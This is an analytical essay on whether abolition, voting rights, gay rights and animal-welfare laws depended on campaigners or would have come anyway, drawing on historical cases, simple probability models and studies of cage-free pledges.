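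Russia is probably the best case for the view that large systems of bondage end without a popular movement. Tsar Alexander II freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs in 1861. After losing the Crimean War, he had told his nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to do it from below. Russia had no petitions on the British scale, and could not have had them. But educated Russians knew what western Europeans thought of serfdom, and it embarrassed them, so the case isn't fully independent of the West.

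East Asian governments restricted slavery long before they had heard of abolitionists such as Thomas Clarkson. The Chinese ruler Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 but had to withdraw the ban three years later. In Japan, Toyotomi Hideyoshi condemned the Portuguese trade in Japanese captives in 1587, and the Tokugawa shoguns banned the sale of people, although poor families continued to bind their daughters to brothels under long contracts. Korea freed about 66,000 government slaves in 1801. Rulers often had a practical motive, since a slave's labour went to the owner, while a free peasant paid taxes and could serve in the army.

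These cases suggest that governments will fairly often limit slavery among their own subjects when it suits them. They are weaker evidence about the Atlantic system, which enslaved foreigners. England freed its own people and later bought foreigners as slaves, with little sense of contradiction.

### Haiti and other abolitions outside Britain

Vermont and Pennsylvania, like Haiti, are exceptions to Brown's claim that every other country followed Britain. Vermont banned adult slavery in its 1777 constitution and Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, both before the London committee existed. But Quakers played a large part in the Pennsylvania law, so it was an earlier product of the same movement.

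Haiti is still the clearest exception. In August 1791 slaves revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where they made up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Two years later, French officials declared the slaves free because they needed soldiers against Spain and Britain, which was fighting on the planters' side. In 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French empire. Napoleon restored it in other French colonies in 1802, but his army failed to reconquer Saint-Domingue, which became independent Haiti in 1804. France abolished slavery for good in 1848.

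The Haitian Revolution showed that enslaved people could end slavery themselves, but its conditions were hard to repeat. In the American South, enslaved people made up only about a third of the population and faced a much larger white militia. Sinha also describes how Haiti's example made slaveholders elsewhere more vigilant. The revolution freed half a million people, but with Haiti's plantations in ruins, Cuban planters took over much of its market and enslaved many others to supply it.

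Revolts did more to end slavery where an abolitionist campaign already existed. Drescher notes that leaders of the 1823 revolt in Demerara and the 1831 revolt in Jamaica tried to limit violence and negotiate, and that these efforts strengthened the abolitionists in Britain and hastened emancipation. Without a campaign in London, the Jamaican revolt might have been remembered as another failed revolt.

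Slaves could also gain freedom through war. Armies on both sides of the Spanish American wars of independence offered freedom to slaves who enlisted, and Chile abolished slavery in 1823. But Chile had only a few thousand slaves. By the 1820s, Davis observed, the only large slave societies left in the Americas were the southern United States, Cuba and Brazil.

### Profitable to the end

Slavery was not dying out in any of the three countries. By 1860 there were nearly 4 million slaves in the United States, and owners could have sold them for around $3 billion, more than the country had invested in railways and factories combined. Within fifty years, slaveholders had moved about 900,000 people from the eastern states to the new cotton lands further west. Cuban planters ran some of the most modern sugar mills in the world. Slave prices kept rising in all three, which would not have happened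 if buyers had expected slavery to end soon or become unprofitable.

Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman shocked many readers in 1974 by arguing that American slavery was efficient and could adapt to many kinds of work, including mining and factories. According to the review essay, later research has largely supported them on this, and slavery flourished in all three countries until governments moved to abolish it. Cuba's Spanish rulers did so only in 1886.

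British pressure reduced the supply of new slaves, but only modestly. About 2.25 million Africans reached the Americas between 1811 and 1860, most of them illegally. Eltis estimates that about 290,000 more, or 13%, would have made the crossing without Britain's navy, diplomats and moral influence. If Britain's own trade had stayed legal, it would have carried at least 250,000 between 1811 and 1830. British pressure mattered a good deal in Brazil, which enforced its own ban on the trade only after British warships attacked slave ships in its waters in 1850.

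Slavery might still have become unprofitable eventually. Two economic studies that Figueroa and Fouka cite suggest how support for it could have weakened. In the American South, proslavery attitudes softened where planters lost their advantage in growing cotton. In Brazil, districts that could attract immigrant workers were more willing to support emancipation. Slaveholders evidently cared less about slavery once they no longer needed it as much. But abolitionists were already pressing them in both countries, and politicians in a slave state can preserve slavery long after it has stopped being profitable for most people.

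### Forced labour under Hitler and Stalin

Rich, literate, industrial societies still had uses for forced labour. In 1944, more than 7 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war worked in Germany, most of them against their will. They made up about a quarter of the workforce. The SS rented concentration camp prisoners to companies, and Nazi planners meant to keep millions of Slavs as a labouring caste after the war. In the Soviet Union, about 18 million people passed through the Gulag's camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953.

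Germany and Russia had both abolished serfdom within the previous century and a half, and both had accepted the general view that slavery was wrong, yet their governments still used forced labour. So it's hard to believe that industry and schooling would have made slavery unthinkable by 1930 if no movement had discredited it.

But neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union brought back legal markets in which private citizens could buy people and leave them to their children. Neither government called its forced labour slavery, and the Allies prosecuted German leaders at Nuremberg for slave labour. Germany's forced labourers were freed by invasion, whereas the Soviet leadership released more than a million prisoners within months of Stalin's death, partly because the camps cost too much and produced too little. Prisoners had gone on strike and revolted, but no Soviet campaigner led a public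 movement against the camps as Thomas Clarkson had helped to do against the British slave trade.

### The chances of survival

The question is too broad to put odds on, because slavery ended at different times in different places. It was still legal in Arabia, Ethiopia and elsewhere in 1900 despite the abolitionists, and Mauritania abolished it only in 1981. A narrower question is whether slavery would have ended in one large slave economy, such as Brazil's, if no abolitionist movement had started in Britain or North America in the eighteenth century. We can model this by assuming a fixed chance each decade from 1830 on that something else would end slavery there, whether a revolt, a war, falling profits or a later movement.

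| Chance of ending per decade | Still legal in 1900 | Still legal today |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 48% | 12% |
| 5% | 70% | 36% |
| 2% | 87% | 67% |

Williams thought slavery was already failing, so his account implies roughly the top row. If industry reliably brings opponents of slavery to power, as Davis's theory suggests, 10% seems about right. Brown's remark that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century fits 5%, which would give slavery an even chance of lasting until about 1965. MacAskill's suggestion that slavery might be widespread today requires a figure near the bottom of the table, if "might" means more than a remote possibility.

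The trade figures are strong evidence against the top row. Without the abolitionists, slavery would have had about an even chance of surviving to 1900 on Davis's theory, and would likely have survived on Brown's and MacAskill's views. These estimates are modest, since Brazil kept slavery until 1888 even with the whole movement against it. Survival to the present is harder to judge. Haiti, Russia and the Soviet amnesty all suggest that bondage can end for reasons that have little to do with campaigners, and governments might have freed slaves to fill their armies in the two world wars. But rulers in the industrial age also went back to forced labour on a huge scale. For a single country, a chance of between one in ten and one in three that slavery would have survived to the present seems reasonable. The chance that at least one of the three big slave societies would have kept it is higher.

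Even a one-in-ten chance that slavery would have lasted matters for MacAskill's argument, because slavery that never ends is worse than any delay in ending it. But the table assumes that the chance of abolition stays the same over time. Slavery's survival to today becomes much less likely if that chance rises as more people get the vote, and more likely if slaveholding states grow rich and help each other suppress revolts.

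Better evidence could narrow the range. Korea's slave population had been shrinking for generations before 1801. The higher rates in the table would look more plausible if historians could show that ordinary economic change caused this decline, or that factory owners in places like Belgium or the Rhineland turned against slavery without reading British pamphlets. They would look less plausible if historians found more cases like Catalonia's, where manufacturers defended slavery because they profited from it. Records of American slaveholders' plans in the 1850s would also help, particularly any that show whether they expected to put their slaves to work in factories once cotton was no longer profitable.

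## Groups that won rights by pressing their own claims

Most of the Britons who campaigned against slavery had never been slaves. Workers, women and gay people did much more of their own campaigning. They went on strike, marched and argued with their relatives, and those with the vote could punish politicians who ignored them. Animals can do none of this, so the more these groups owed their success to actions only their own members could take, the worse animals' prospects look.

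### Votes as insurance against revolution

In 1830 a small elite ran Britain, and over the next century it gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite did this because it feared revolution. They also have to explain why it gave up power when it could have handed out money instead.

They answer that nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying. The poor can threaten to revolt only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war. Once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this. With the vote, the poor can set taxes in quiet years too.

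In simplified form, suppose a poor family earns *y* a year, the elite can transfer at most *t* to it, and a revolution would leave it with *r*. A revolt is possible in a fraction *q* of years. If the elite pays only when threatened, the family averages *y* + *qt*. With the vote it gets *y* + *t*. So when

*y* + *qt* < *r* < *y* + *t*,

occasional transfers won't prevent a revolution but the vote will. Let *y* be 10, *t* be 5 and *r* be 14. If a revolt is possible one year in ten, transfers bring the family's average to only 10.5, and it would do better to revolt. If a revolt is possible nine years in ten, the average is 14.5, and the elite can keep its power by paying.

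Well-organized workers may therefore be less likely to win power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century. Bismarck gave its workers a welfare state, but an oligarchy kept control until 1918. For animals *q* is zero, so in this model they would get neither transfers nor power.

The British record fits the theory fairly well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed years of riots, and the prime minister, Charles Grey, told the Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that educated people across Europe had read Rousseau and Paine by the early 1800s, yet Germany and Sweden became full democracies only around 1918, after war and the Russian Revolution had frightened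 their elites. Changing values alone don't easily explain that delay.

Fear of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions abroad as a stand-in. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event in other countries was associated with a 75% rise in the odds that a country would reform its suffrage. A 5% chance of reform in a given year, for example, would rise to about 8%. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education and war, among other things. But revolutions also spread ideas, so some reformers may have been inspired rather than afraid.

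Closer studies of the 1832 Reform Act disagree about the role of riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots (a rural uprising of 1830–31) within 10 km of each English constituency and found that nearby riots helped reformers win seats. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalysed their data and rejected the claims that the riots got the bill passed and that voters acted from fear.

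In March 1831 the Reform Bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared MPs from different areas and found that violence in towns had some influence on their votes but violence in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than fear, and some MPs supported the bill because their area would gain seats. With a one-vote margin, any of these influences could have decided the result, though a defeated bill might have come back the next year.

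Elites may also gain from sharing power. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a wider electorate pushes politicians to offer programmes that benefit nearly everyone instead of favours for a few. By contrast, Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found only limited support for modernization theory in the votes on reform.

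The importance of petitions is mildly encouraging for animals, because people can petition on their behalf. But many of the 1831 petitioners wanted something for themselves, which gave them good reason to keep pressing until they got it.

### Women's votes in New Zealand and Switzerland

British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed a house belonging to the politician David Lloyd George, but they couldn't have overthrown the state, as Acemoglu and Robinson accept. They attribute women's suffrage mostly to changed social values, and add that votes for women didn't threaten to move money from rich to poor. This doesn't explain why values changed when they did.

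Wealth doesn't explain when women won the vote. Finland was poor when its women won it in 1906. Switzerland was one of the richest countries in Europe in 1959, when two-thirds of the men who voted rejected women's suffrage in national elections. Two-thirds approved it in 1971. The delay was partly because the Swiss constitution required a referendum, so suffragists had to persuade a majority of the men who voted, rather than only a majority of legislators as in most countries.

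New Zealand's women's suffrage bill nearly failed in 1893. Nearly 32,000 women, close to a quarter of the adult women of European descent, signed that year's thirteen suffrage petitions. Even so, the upper house passed the bill by only 20 votes to 18. The premier, Richard Seddon, had tried to defeat it by getting a member of his own party to switch sides, which annoyed two opponents so much that they voted for it.

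In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that the timing of women's suffrage depended on both party competition and organized campaigning. In her account, politicians gave women the vote when they faced close contests and expected to win women's support, and suffragists had to organize well enough to make that support seem likely. In France, the anticlerical Radicals feared that women would vote as their priests told them, and the Senate blocked suffrage bills between the wars, so Frenchwomen got the vote only in 1944. In Britain, many Liberals suspected that women with property would vote Conservative.

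Politicians can misjudge what new voters will do. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the Conservatives widened the male franchise in 1867 and lost the next election. Teele's account assumes only that politicians expect to gain, and it fits the French delay much better than an account based on wealth does.

Nearly every country that holds elections now lets women vote. Countries copied each other, which makes this weaker evidence of inevitability, but women's suffrage seems to have been contingent mainly in its timing. The delay still mattered a great deal. Swiss women couldn't vote in federal elections until 1971, and many died before then. Teele's mechanism, in which parties extend the vote to groups whose support they hope to win, is also missing for animals. Animals can't vote, so a party that helps them can only gain votes from people who care about them, and few of those people choose a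 party for that reason.

### Coming out

Gay people are too few to threaten a revolution or decide many elections by themselves, so in terms of political power their position is closer to that of animals than the position of workers or women was. Yet attitudes to them changed quickly. In the General Social Survey of American adults, the share who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11% in 1988 to 68% in 2018.

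A common explanation is that people discovered they already knew someone gay. Gay people grow up in every kind of family, including those that disapprove of them. About a quarter of Americans told pollsters in 1985 that a friend, relative or co-worker had come out to them, and about three-quarters said so in 2013. That year, the Pew Research Center asked people who had come to support same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds, and about a third said it was because they knew someone gay.

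These figures overstate the effect of contact if gay people come out first to those who seem likely to take it well. Experiments can avoid this problem. In the best-known one, published in *Science* in 2014, gay canvassers seemed to win lasting support for same-sex marriage, but the journal retracted the study the next year because the data could not be trusted. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped to expose it, then ran their own experiment with canvassers in Miami. In their 2016 study, doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

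The conversations worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, so allies can evidently change some minds on a group's behalf. But the canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and few people would recognize that experience in a broiler chicken. Most people know and love some animals, but these are usually dogs and cats. Protecting farmed animals would also require many people to change what they eat, while accepting a gay brother required hardly anyone to make that kind of sacrifice.

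### A chain of movements

Brown claims that one movement makes the next more likely, so animals might still benefit from what earlier movements won. He told 80,000 Hours that the nineteenth-century idea of women's rights "comes directly out of the campaign against slavery". He is more cautious about gay rights, which he is sure could have come without the civil rights movement.

There is good evidence for the first link. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) describes how some seventy women's antislavery societies formed in Britain in the 1820s. The one in Sheffield was the first antislavery society to demand immediate emancipation. Half a million women later signed a petition against the apprenticeships that followed slavery. Women who had organized these campaigns could reasonably ask why they had no vote. Campaigners against child labour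 also copied the abolitionists' practice of finding witnesses for parliamentary hearings.

Movements can also hinder one another. British radicals complained that abolitionists wept for slaves and ignored children in English factories. In 1840 the organizers of an antislavery convention in London refused to seat women as delegates, which helped persuade two Americans there, Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, to call a convention for women's rights. After the Civil War, Stanton opposed the constitutional amendment that gave black men the vote, because it left women out.

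Even if Brown is right, an early victory may do little for a group whose movement comes several steps later. Suppose that each movement has an 80% chance of success if the one before it succeeded and a 40% chance if it failed. The first movement's success then raises the second's chance from 40% to 80%, but the fourth's only from 62% to 69%. If the two chances are 90% and 10% instead, the fourth's rises from 24% to 76%. If animals came fourth, abolition would therefore have helped them much only if each movement's success had been close to necessary for the next.

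The order in which groups receive moral concern isn't fixed either. Several leading abolitionists also campaigned against cruelty to animals, so some concern extended from slaves to cattle without first extending to women or gay people. But animals do seem to be the last to gain protection from profitable uses.

### Whether concern spreads between groups

Caring about one excluded group could also make it easier for the same person to care about another. Anthis and Paez argue that it does. Most of the psychological research they cite is correlational. People who discriminate more by species also tend to show more racism and sexism, and to score higher on social dominance orientation, a preference for ranking some groups above others. Children and adults who see a wide gap between humans and animals also show more racial prejudice.

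These correlations suggest that a general preference for hierarchy underlies several prejudices. They don't show that making someone less racist will make her kinder to pigs, because reducing one prejudice may leave the underlying preference unchanged.

Experiments by Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson, whose work Anthis and Paez also cite, come closer to showing cause. People who read that animals are similar to humans saw immigrants as more fully human and showed less prejudice against them. But here a higher opinion of animals helped people, and anyone who expects the human rights movements to help animals needs evidence of the reverse effect.

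Anthis and Paez also mention historical figures such as Jeremy Bentham, who supported abolishing slavery, equality between the sexes and moral consideration for animals. But Bentham was unusual. Millions of people have supported equal rights for women while eating more chicken than their grandparents did. Anthis and Paez acknowledge that something else, such as economic growth, could explain why concern for different groups increased together, and they don't think further expansion is inevitable.

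People may also care less about beings they see as more distant from themselves. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people on average rank stigmatized and foreign groups above more sentient animals, which they rank above less sentient ones, a category that includes chickens and fish. If concern spreads mostly to the beings closest to those people already care about, chimpanzees should benefit long before the animals people farm in the largest numbers.

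### Children and their advocates

Children are the nearest human comparison to animals, since the youngest can't campaign. In 1874 a mission worker in New York, Etta Wheeler, learned of a girl named Mary Ellen Wilson whose guardian beat her. When Wheeler couldn't get the authorities to act, she went to Henry Bergh, who had founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Bergh's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, brought the case, and the guardian went to jail for a year. Bergh and Gerry then helped found the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children.

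Assaulting a child was already illegal at the time of Mary Ellen's case, but no organization had taken on the job of enforcing the law. Popular accounts wrongly say that the court protected her as an animal because no law protected children. Britain's Parliament did protect cattle first, in 1822, and passed its first act specifically against cruelty to children in 1889.

Advocates for children have since won a lot. Sweden banned all physical punishment of children in 1979, and dozens of countries have followed, including New Zealand in 2007. Two years later, 87% of voters in a non-binding referendum there said that smacking should not be a crime, but the government kept the law. Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, scored a range of movements on changes in law, opinion and behaviour, partly from his own rough impressions, and placed children's rights and antislavery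 among the most successful. Both movements relied heavily on allies, so a group evidently doesn't need to lead its own campaign to win.

Children had advantages that animals lack. Every legislator had once been a child, and most had children of their own. Governments wanted healthy workers and soldiers, and adult workers wanted children out of the factories because children accepted lower wages. Abused children could grow up and describe what had happened to them.

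Even with these advantages, reformers took much longer to stop harm that was profitable. The United States had no lasting federal limits on child labour until 1938, 64 years after the Mary Ellen case. Laws that forbid beating a horse but exempt common farming practices follow a similar pattern.

### How farm animals differ from slaves

Anthis and Anthis wrote their study for the Sentience Institute, which wants to end animal farming. They list differences that could make that harder or easier than ending slavery, but they treat the victims' lack of a political voice mainly as a similarity. The British public heard about slavery mostly from white observers, and only one large revolt, in Haiti, freed the people who fought in it.

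I think this plays down what enslaved people did. Anthis and Anthis themselves report that a vice admiral and a senior Colonial Office official warned in 1832 that Britain could lose its colonies if it didn't free the slaves soon. They do list this threat among the differences that make ending animal farming harder. Animal farming also harms society, through disease and climate change, but more slowly, and people can't remove the danger by making a deal with the animals.

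Several other differences make the case for animals harder to win. The public could picture emancipation because some black people already lived as free citizens, and freed slaves could earn wages, buy property and testify in court, whereas a freed hen would still need someone to look after her. Most Britons lived an ocean away from slavery, but people eat animals several times a day, among friends who do the same. Appeals to human rights also helped every group in this section, and those appeals make being human the test for having rights.

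Animal advocates have some advantages that abolitionists lacked. Anthis and Anthis put profits from the slave trade and the plantations at up to 5% of British national income, whereas all of American agriculture, crops included, makes up about 0.7% of the economy. But a small share of the economy doesn't guarantee little political influence, since farmers in many rich countries win large subsidies despite their small numbers. Campaigners today also have better evidence, including film from inside farms and slaughterhouses. They can appeal to people who worry about the climate or public health, and to women, who now vote and tend to support animal rights more than men do.

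Farmed animals outnumber people by at least 14 to 1, while Britons outnumbered the empire's slaves by more than 21 to 1. Anthis and Anthis can't tell whether this difference helps or hurts the case for animals, because a larger number of victims may make the wrong seem greater or may make the practice seem too big to end.

I think the most important difference between abolishing slavery and banning animal farming is the effect on the product. Britons could still buy the same sugar after abolition, though Anthis and Anthis cite an estimate that they paid 48% more for it in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. A ban on animal farming would leave people without meat unless someone could make it, or something just as good, without the animal.

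## Were animal-protection laws won by campaigns, wealth or technology?

No country has banned animal farming, but lawmakers have forbidden people to beat horses, keep hens in bare cages and, in most of the world, hunt whales for profit. Animal advocates usually take the credit for these reforms, but some might have happened without their campaigns as voters grew richer or machines improved.

### Bull-baiting and the cattle act

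Britain's Parliament considered at least five bills before it passed its first law against cruelty to animals. In 1800 the House of Commons voted 43 to 42 against William Pulteney's bill to ban bull-baiting, in which people tethered a bull and set dogs on it. It rejected another bill by 13 votes in 1802. A broader bill from Lord Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, failed in 1809. In 1821 MPs laughed at a proposal to protect donkeys as well as horses, but the Commons passed a bill from Richard Martin, an Irish MP. The Lords stopped it, and Martin did not get a law passed until 1822.

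The law Martin won, *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle*, applied to anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" beat or abused a horse, cow, sheep or similar animal. People could still work these animals and eat them. According to The Victorian Web, Martin tried and failed to get bull-baiting and dog fights banned in 1823, and to extend the law to cats, dogs and monkeys a year later. Bull-baiting stayed legal until 1835.

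Many of the reformers were also abolitionists. *Abolishing Cruelty* (Carey, 2020) describes how some abolitionists took up cruelty to animals after the mid-1790s, when war with France had stalled their campaign against the slave trade. When Parliament banned the trade in 1807, Wilberforce asked a friend, "what shall we abolish next?" In 1824 he attended the first meeting of the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (SPCA, later the RSPCA), chaired by Thomas Fowell Buxton, who soon led the campaign for emancipation in Parliament. The Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick wrote against bull-baiting in 1809 and against cruelty at London's Smithfield meat market in 1823, a year before her pamphlet demanding immediate freedom for slaves.

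Li's *The animal cause and its greater traditions* traces reform for people and reform for animals to the same two sources. Eighteenth-century novels and poems taught educated readers to admire people who felt for others' pain. Evangelical preachers taught that humans should treat the animals in their charge as kindly as God treated them. Li argues that the two movements flourished and declined together, reaching a low point during the world wars and reviving in the 1960s.

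This is some evidence that a broad change in feeling mattered more than particular campaigners. But the feeling existed long before anyone legislated. In 1760, 62 years before Martin's Act, a cull of stray dogs angered Londoners. It is also unclear whether the writers Carey studies changed any votes. He says himself that Heyrick's pamphlets had few readers, and that another abolitionist's attack on bull-baiting apparently never got a review.

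Some supporters of these laws also cared more about order than about animals. Carey cites the historian Emma Griffin, who thinks bull-baiting declined mainly because town authorities disliked rowdy crowds in public places. Li points out that the early movement targeted carters and bull-baiters but kept quiet about upper-class fox-hunting and pigeon-shooting. The ban on bull-baiting would therefore probably have come without animal advocates, and perhaps not much later than it did.

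The British cattle act depended more on advocates, though not on Martin in particular, since several other people had sponsored similar bills. Maine made it a crime to beat horses and cattle cruelly in 1821, a year before Britain did. Saxony followed in 1838 and France in 1850. Wealth doesn't explain these dates well. The Dutch were about as rich as the British in the 1820s, but their first national law against cruelty took effect only in 1886. Advocates therefore seem to have brought the British act forward, perhaps by a few decades.

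Advocates probably made more difference after the law passed. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The History of the RSPCA*, magistrates were slow to apply it, and earlier attempts to found a society, in Liverpool in 1809 and in London in 1822, had failed. The SPCA paid inspectors and took 63 people to court in its first year. The police had little interest in prosecuting these cases, and animals couldn't report abuse themselves.

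### Henry Bergh's society

American states had a similar problem. New York had banned cruelty to horses and cattle in 1829, but hardly anyone enforced the ban until Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) in 1866. He was a rich New Yorker who had served as a diplomat in Russia and visited the RSPCA on his way home. The state let his society's agents enforce the law, and in 1867 it extended protection to "any living creature".

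Judges did not always accept this. In one of his first cases, Bergh prosecuted a ship's captain who had carried live turtles to market on their backs, with ropes through holes in their flippers. The court let the captain off.

By the ASPCA's account, 37 of the 38 states had anti-cruelty laws when Bergh died in 1888. Caroline White in Philadelphia and George Angell in Boston had started their own societies within about two years of his, so others were ready to do the work. All three were following London's example, so the American laws are more a continuation of the British case than a second test of it. Bergh probably brought enforcement to New York some years sooner but had little effect on whether American states passed cruelty laws.

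### Ruth Harrison and the battery cage

None of these laws did much for hens in cages, which became common on British farms in the 1950s. A farmer who crowds hens to produce cheap eggs isn't being wantonly cruel in the sense used in Martin's Act.

*Bearing Witness* (Kirchhelle 2021) describes how intensive farming became a political issue in Britain. Around 1960, a small group called the Crusade Against All Cruelty to Animals pushed a leaflet under the door of Ruth Harrison, a Quaker. She began work on a book the next year and persuaded Rachel Carson, the author of *Silent Spring*, to write a foreword. The book, *Animal Machines*, came out in March 1964, the same month as Harrison's articles in the *Observer* newspaper. By the end of that month, the Ministry of Agriculture had decided to set up a committee on intensive farming.

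The committee, under the zoologist Roger Brambell, reported in December 1965. It held that a farm animal should at least be able to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. A hen in a battery cage couldn't do all of these. The government responded by setting up an advisory committee, on which Harrison sat, and by issuing voluntary codes in 1971. Britain banned narrow crates for veal calves in 1990 and stalls that kept sows from turning round in 1999.

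The government inquiry followed Harrison's book by only a few weeks, which is unusually good evidence that the book caused it to happen in 1964. But the timing doesn't show that Britain would never have held one otherwise. Other people were already working on the issue. John Dugdale, an MP, had introduced a bill on intensive farming in 1960, and someone other than Harrison had written the leaflet. Without Harrison, Britain would quite likely have held a similar inquiry by the mid-1970s, when a new generation of activists and philosophers took up the subject.

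Other European countries also moved against cages without her. Swiss voters approved an animal protection law in 1978 that ended battery cages by the end of 1991. Sweden passed a law against them in 1988, after a campaign by Astrid Lindgren, the author of the Pippi Longstocking books. The European Union agreed in 1999 to ban them from 2012. It is hard to find a country that banned battery cages before organized groups had demanded it. Egg producers had no reason to ask for a ban, and most shoppers went on buying the cheapest eggs. The European ban seems to have required a movement, but who took part in it seems to have affected only when the ban came.

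The ban achieved less than its name suggests, because it allowed "enriched" cages. These have a perch, a nest and at least 750 square centimetres per hen, compared with 550 in the old cages. A sheet of A4 paper covers about 620. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, were in enriched cages in 2025. That leaves roughly 257 million outside cages, though the 1999 law didn't require farmers to keep any hens that way. Much of the move out of cages came from national laws, supermarkets' decisions and a rule that every egg must carry a code showing how the hen was kept.

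The Commission has since drafted a law to end enriched cages too. FarmingUK reports a leaked estimate that the draft's reforms would raise the price of eggs by about 0.53%. If that is even roughly right, Europeans could have afforded the change decades ago, and lack of money did not cause the delay. Nearly 1.4 million people had signed a petition against cages, and their campaign won a court ruling over the issue in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026). The petition has only partly shaped the Commission's plans. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports that they cover hens, broiler chickens and pigs but leave out ducks and rabbits.

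### Equally rich places with different laws

Comparing rich countries is a fair way to test how much wealth matters. New Zealand banned battery cages from the start of 2023. Australia is culturally similar and about a third richer per person, but its ministers agreed that year to give farmers until as late as 2036 to phase them out. The United States is richer than almost every country in the European Union and has no federal law on how farmers house their animals.

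Wealth is a better explanation within the European Union. In the early 2020s most hens in Poland and Spain still lived in cages, while Germany and Austria kept few or none that way. Wealth is a poor guide to whether a country has a law, but it may well help explain how far the country goes beyond the legal minimum, since richer shoppers don't mind paying a little extra.

American states offer a closer comparison, because about half of them let citizens put a law on the ballot. Voters banned narrow stalls for pregnant sows in Florida in 2002 and in Arizona in 2006. California's Proposition 2, in 2008, required that hens have room to turn round and spread their wings, and the state's legislators later applied the same standard to all eggs sold there. Proposition 12, in 2018, replaced this rather vague wording with exact areas and then required cage-free housing, again for all eggs sold in the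 state. Californians eat about 11 billion eggs a year, which takes about 40 million hens.

Campaigners have to write such a measure and collect hundreds of thousands of signatures for it, because no egg producer would. Iowa, which has more laying hens than any other state, does not let citizens put measures on the ballot and has no cage ban. The threat of a vote can be enough to win concessions. In 2010, Ohio's farm organizations accepted limits on crates and new cages after advocates had gathered signatures for a ballot measure and offered to withdraw it.

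California's law is therefore among the clearest cases of an outcome that depended on advocacy. The state's voters would probably have backed a similar measure in 1998 or 2028, but without advocates they would not have had one to vote on. Advocates might not get the same result elsewhere, because they chose a state with sympathetic voters and a small share of the country's pig farms.

### What cage-free pledges changed

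Campaigners have also bypassed legislators and pressured companies directly. American food businesses began promising in 2005 to buy only cage-free eggs, and by 2022 nearly 500 companies with operations in the country had made that promise. Some agreed after talking to animal groups, and others after protests, newspaper advertisements and undercover investigations. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) cites a figure from one of these groups, The Humane League, that nearly half of American laying hens are now cage-free. In a flock of about 300 million, that is somewhat under 150 million birds.

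Open Philanthropy, the campaigns' main funder, is confident that they caused the change, though it has obvious reasons to believe this. Its *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* says that caged chickens are very unlikely to get out without campaigns. In an earlier post on the American pledges, it was equally confident that companies would not have made them without advocates, but didn't set out the case.

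*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) is the best attempt to measure the effect of pledges. It followed 44 countries from 2006 to 2018 and compared each country with itself as pledges accumulated, allowing for cage laws and bird flu outbreaks. Each additional pledge raised the share of hens in cage-free housing by an estimated 0.035 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). In 2017, for example, Canadian companies made 16 new pledges, which by this estimate moved 0.56% of Canada's hens, or nearly 147,000 birds, into cage-free housing.

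If the same figure held for 500 American pledges, they would account for 17.5 percentage points, or about 52 million hens, which is well under half of the cage-free flock. This is only a rough guide, because it applies an average over 44 countries to a single very large one. The data also end in 2018, and many companies had set themselves a deadline of 2025, so the estimate misses most of the time they had to deliver.

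The estimate may also be too high. When Mendez and Peacock used simpler linear models, the effect of a pledge fell to 0.014 points and could have been due to chance. At that rate, 500 pledges would account for 21 million hens. They looked for signs that more cage-free housing was leading companies to make pledges and found none. But campaigners presumably choose companies and countries where they expect to win, and some of those would have changed later without them. Mendez and Peacock also disclose a connection between their affiliations and The Humane League, though they published their data and registered the analysis in advance.

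Their results for laws are harder to interpret. Countries that had a cage law throughout the period had about 61 percentage points more of their hens in cage-free housing than countries that never had one. Yet when a country's law came into force, the share rose by only 0.04 points in their preferred model and by about 5 in the linear ones. Most of the laws were European and took effect at the same time, which leaves little to compare. Countries that pass such laws may already keep fewer hens in cages, or farmers may switch early once they know a ban is coming, in which case the method would underestimate the law's effect.

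Mendez and Peacock also cite an earlier model of the American egg market, by Sarek, in which pledges account for 2.1 to 10 percentage points of the growth in cage-free eggs from 2005 to 2018. Sarek gets the higher figure by attributing to campaigns all the growth that prices, shoppers' tastes and earlier trends can't explain, and the lower one by assuming that a campaign only gets a company to act 12 to 18 months sooner than it would have anyway.

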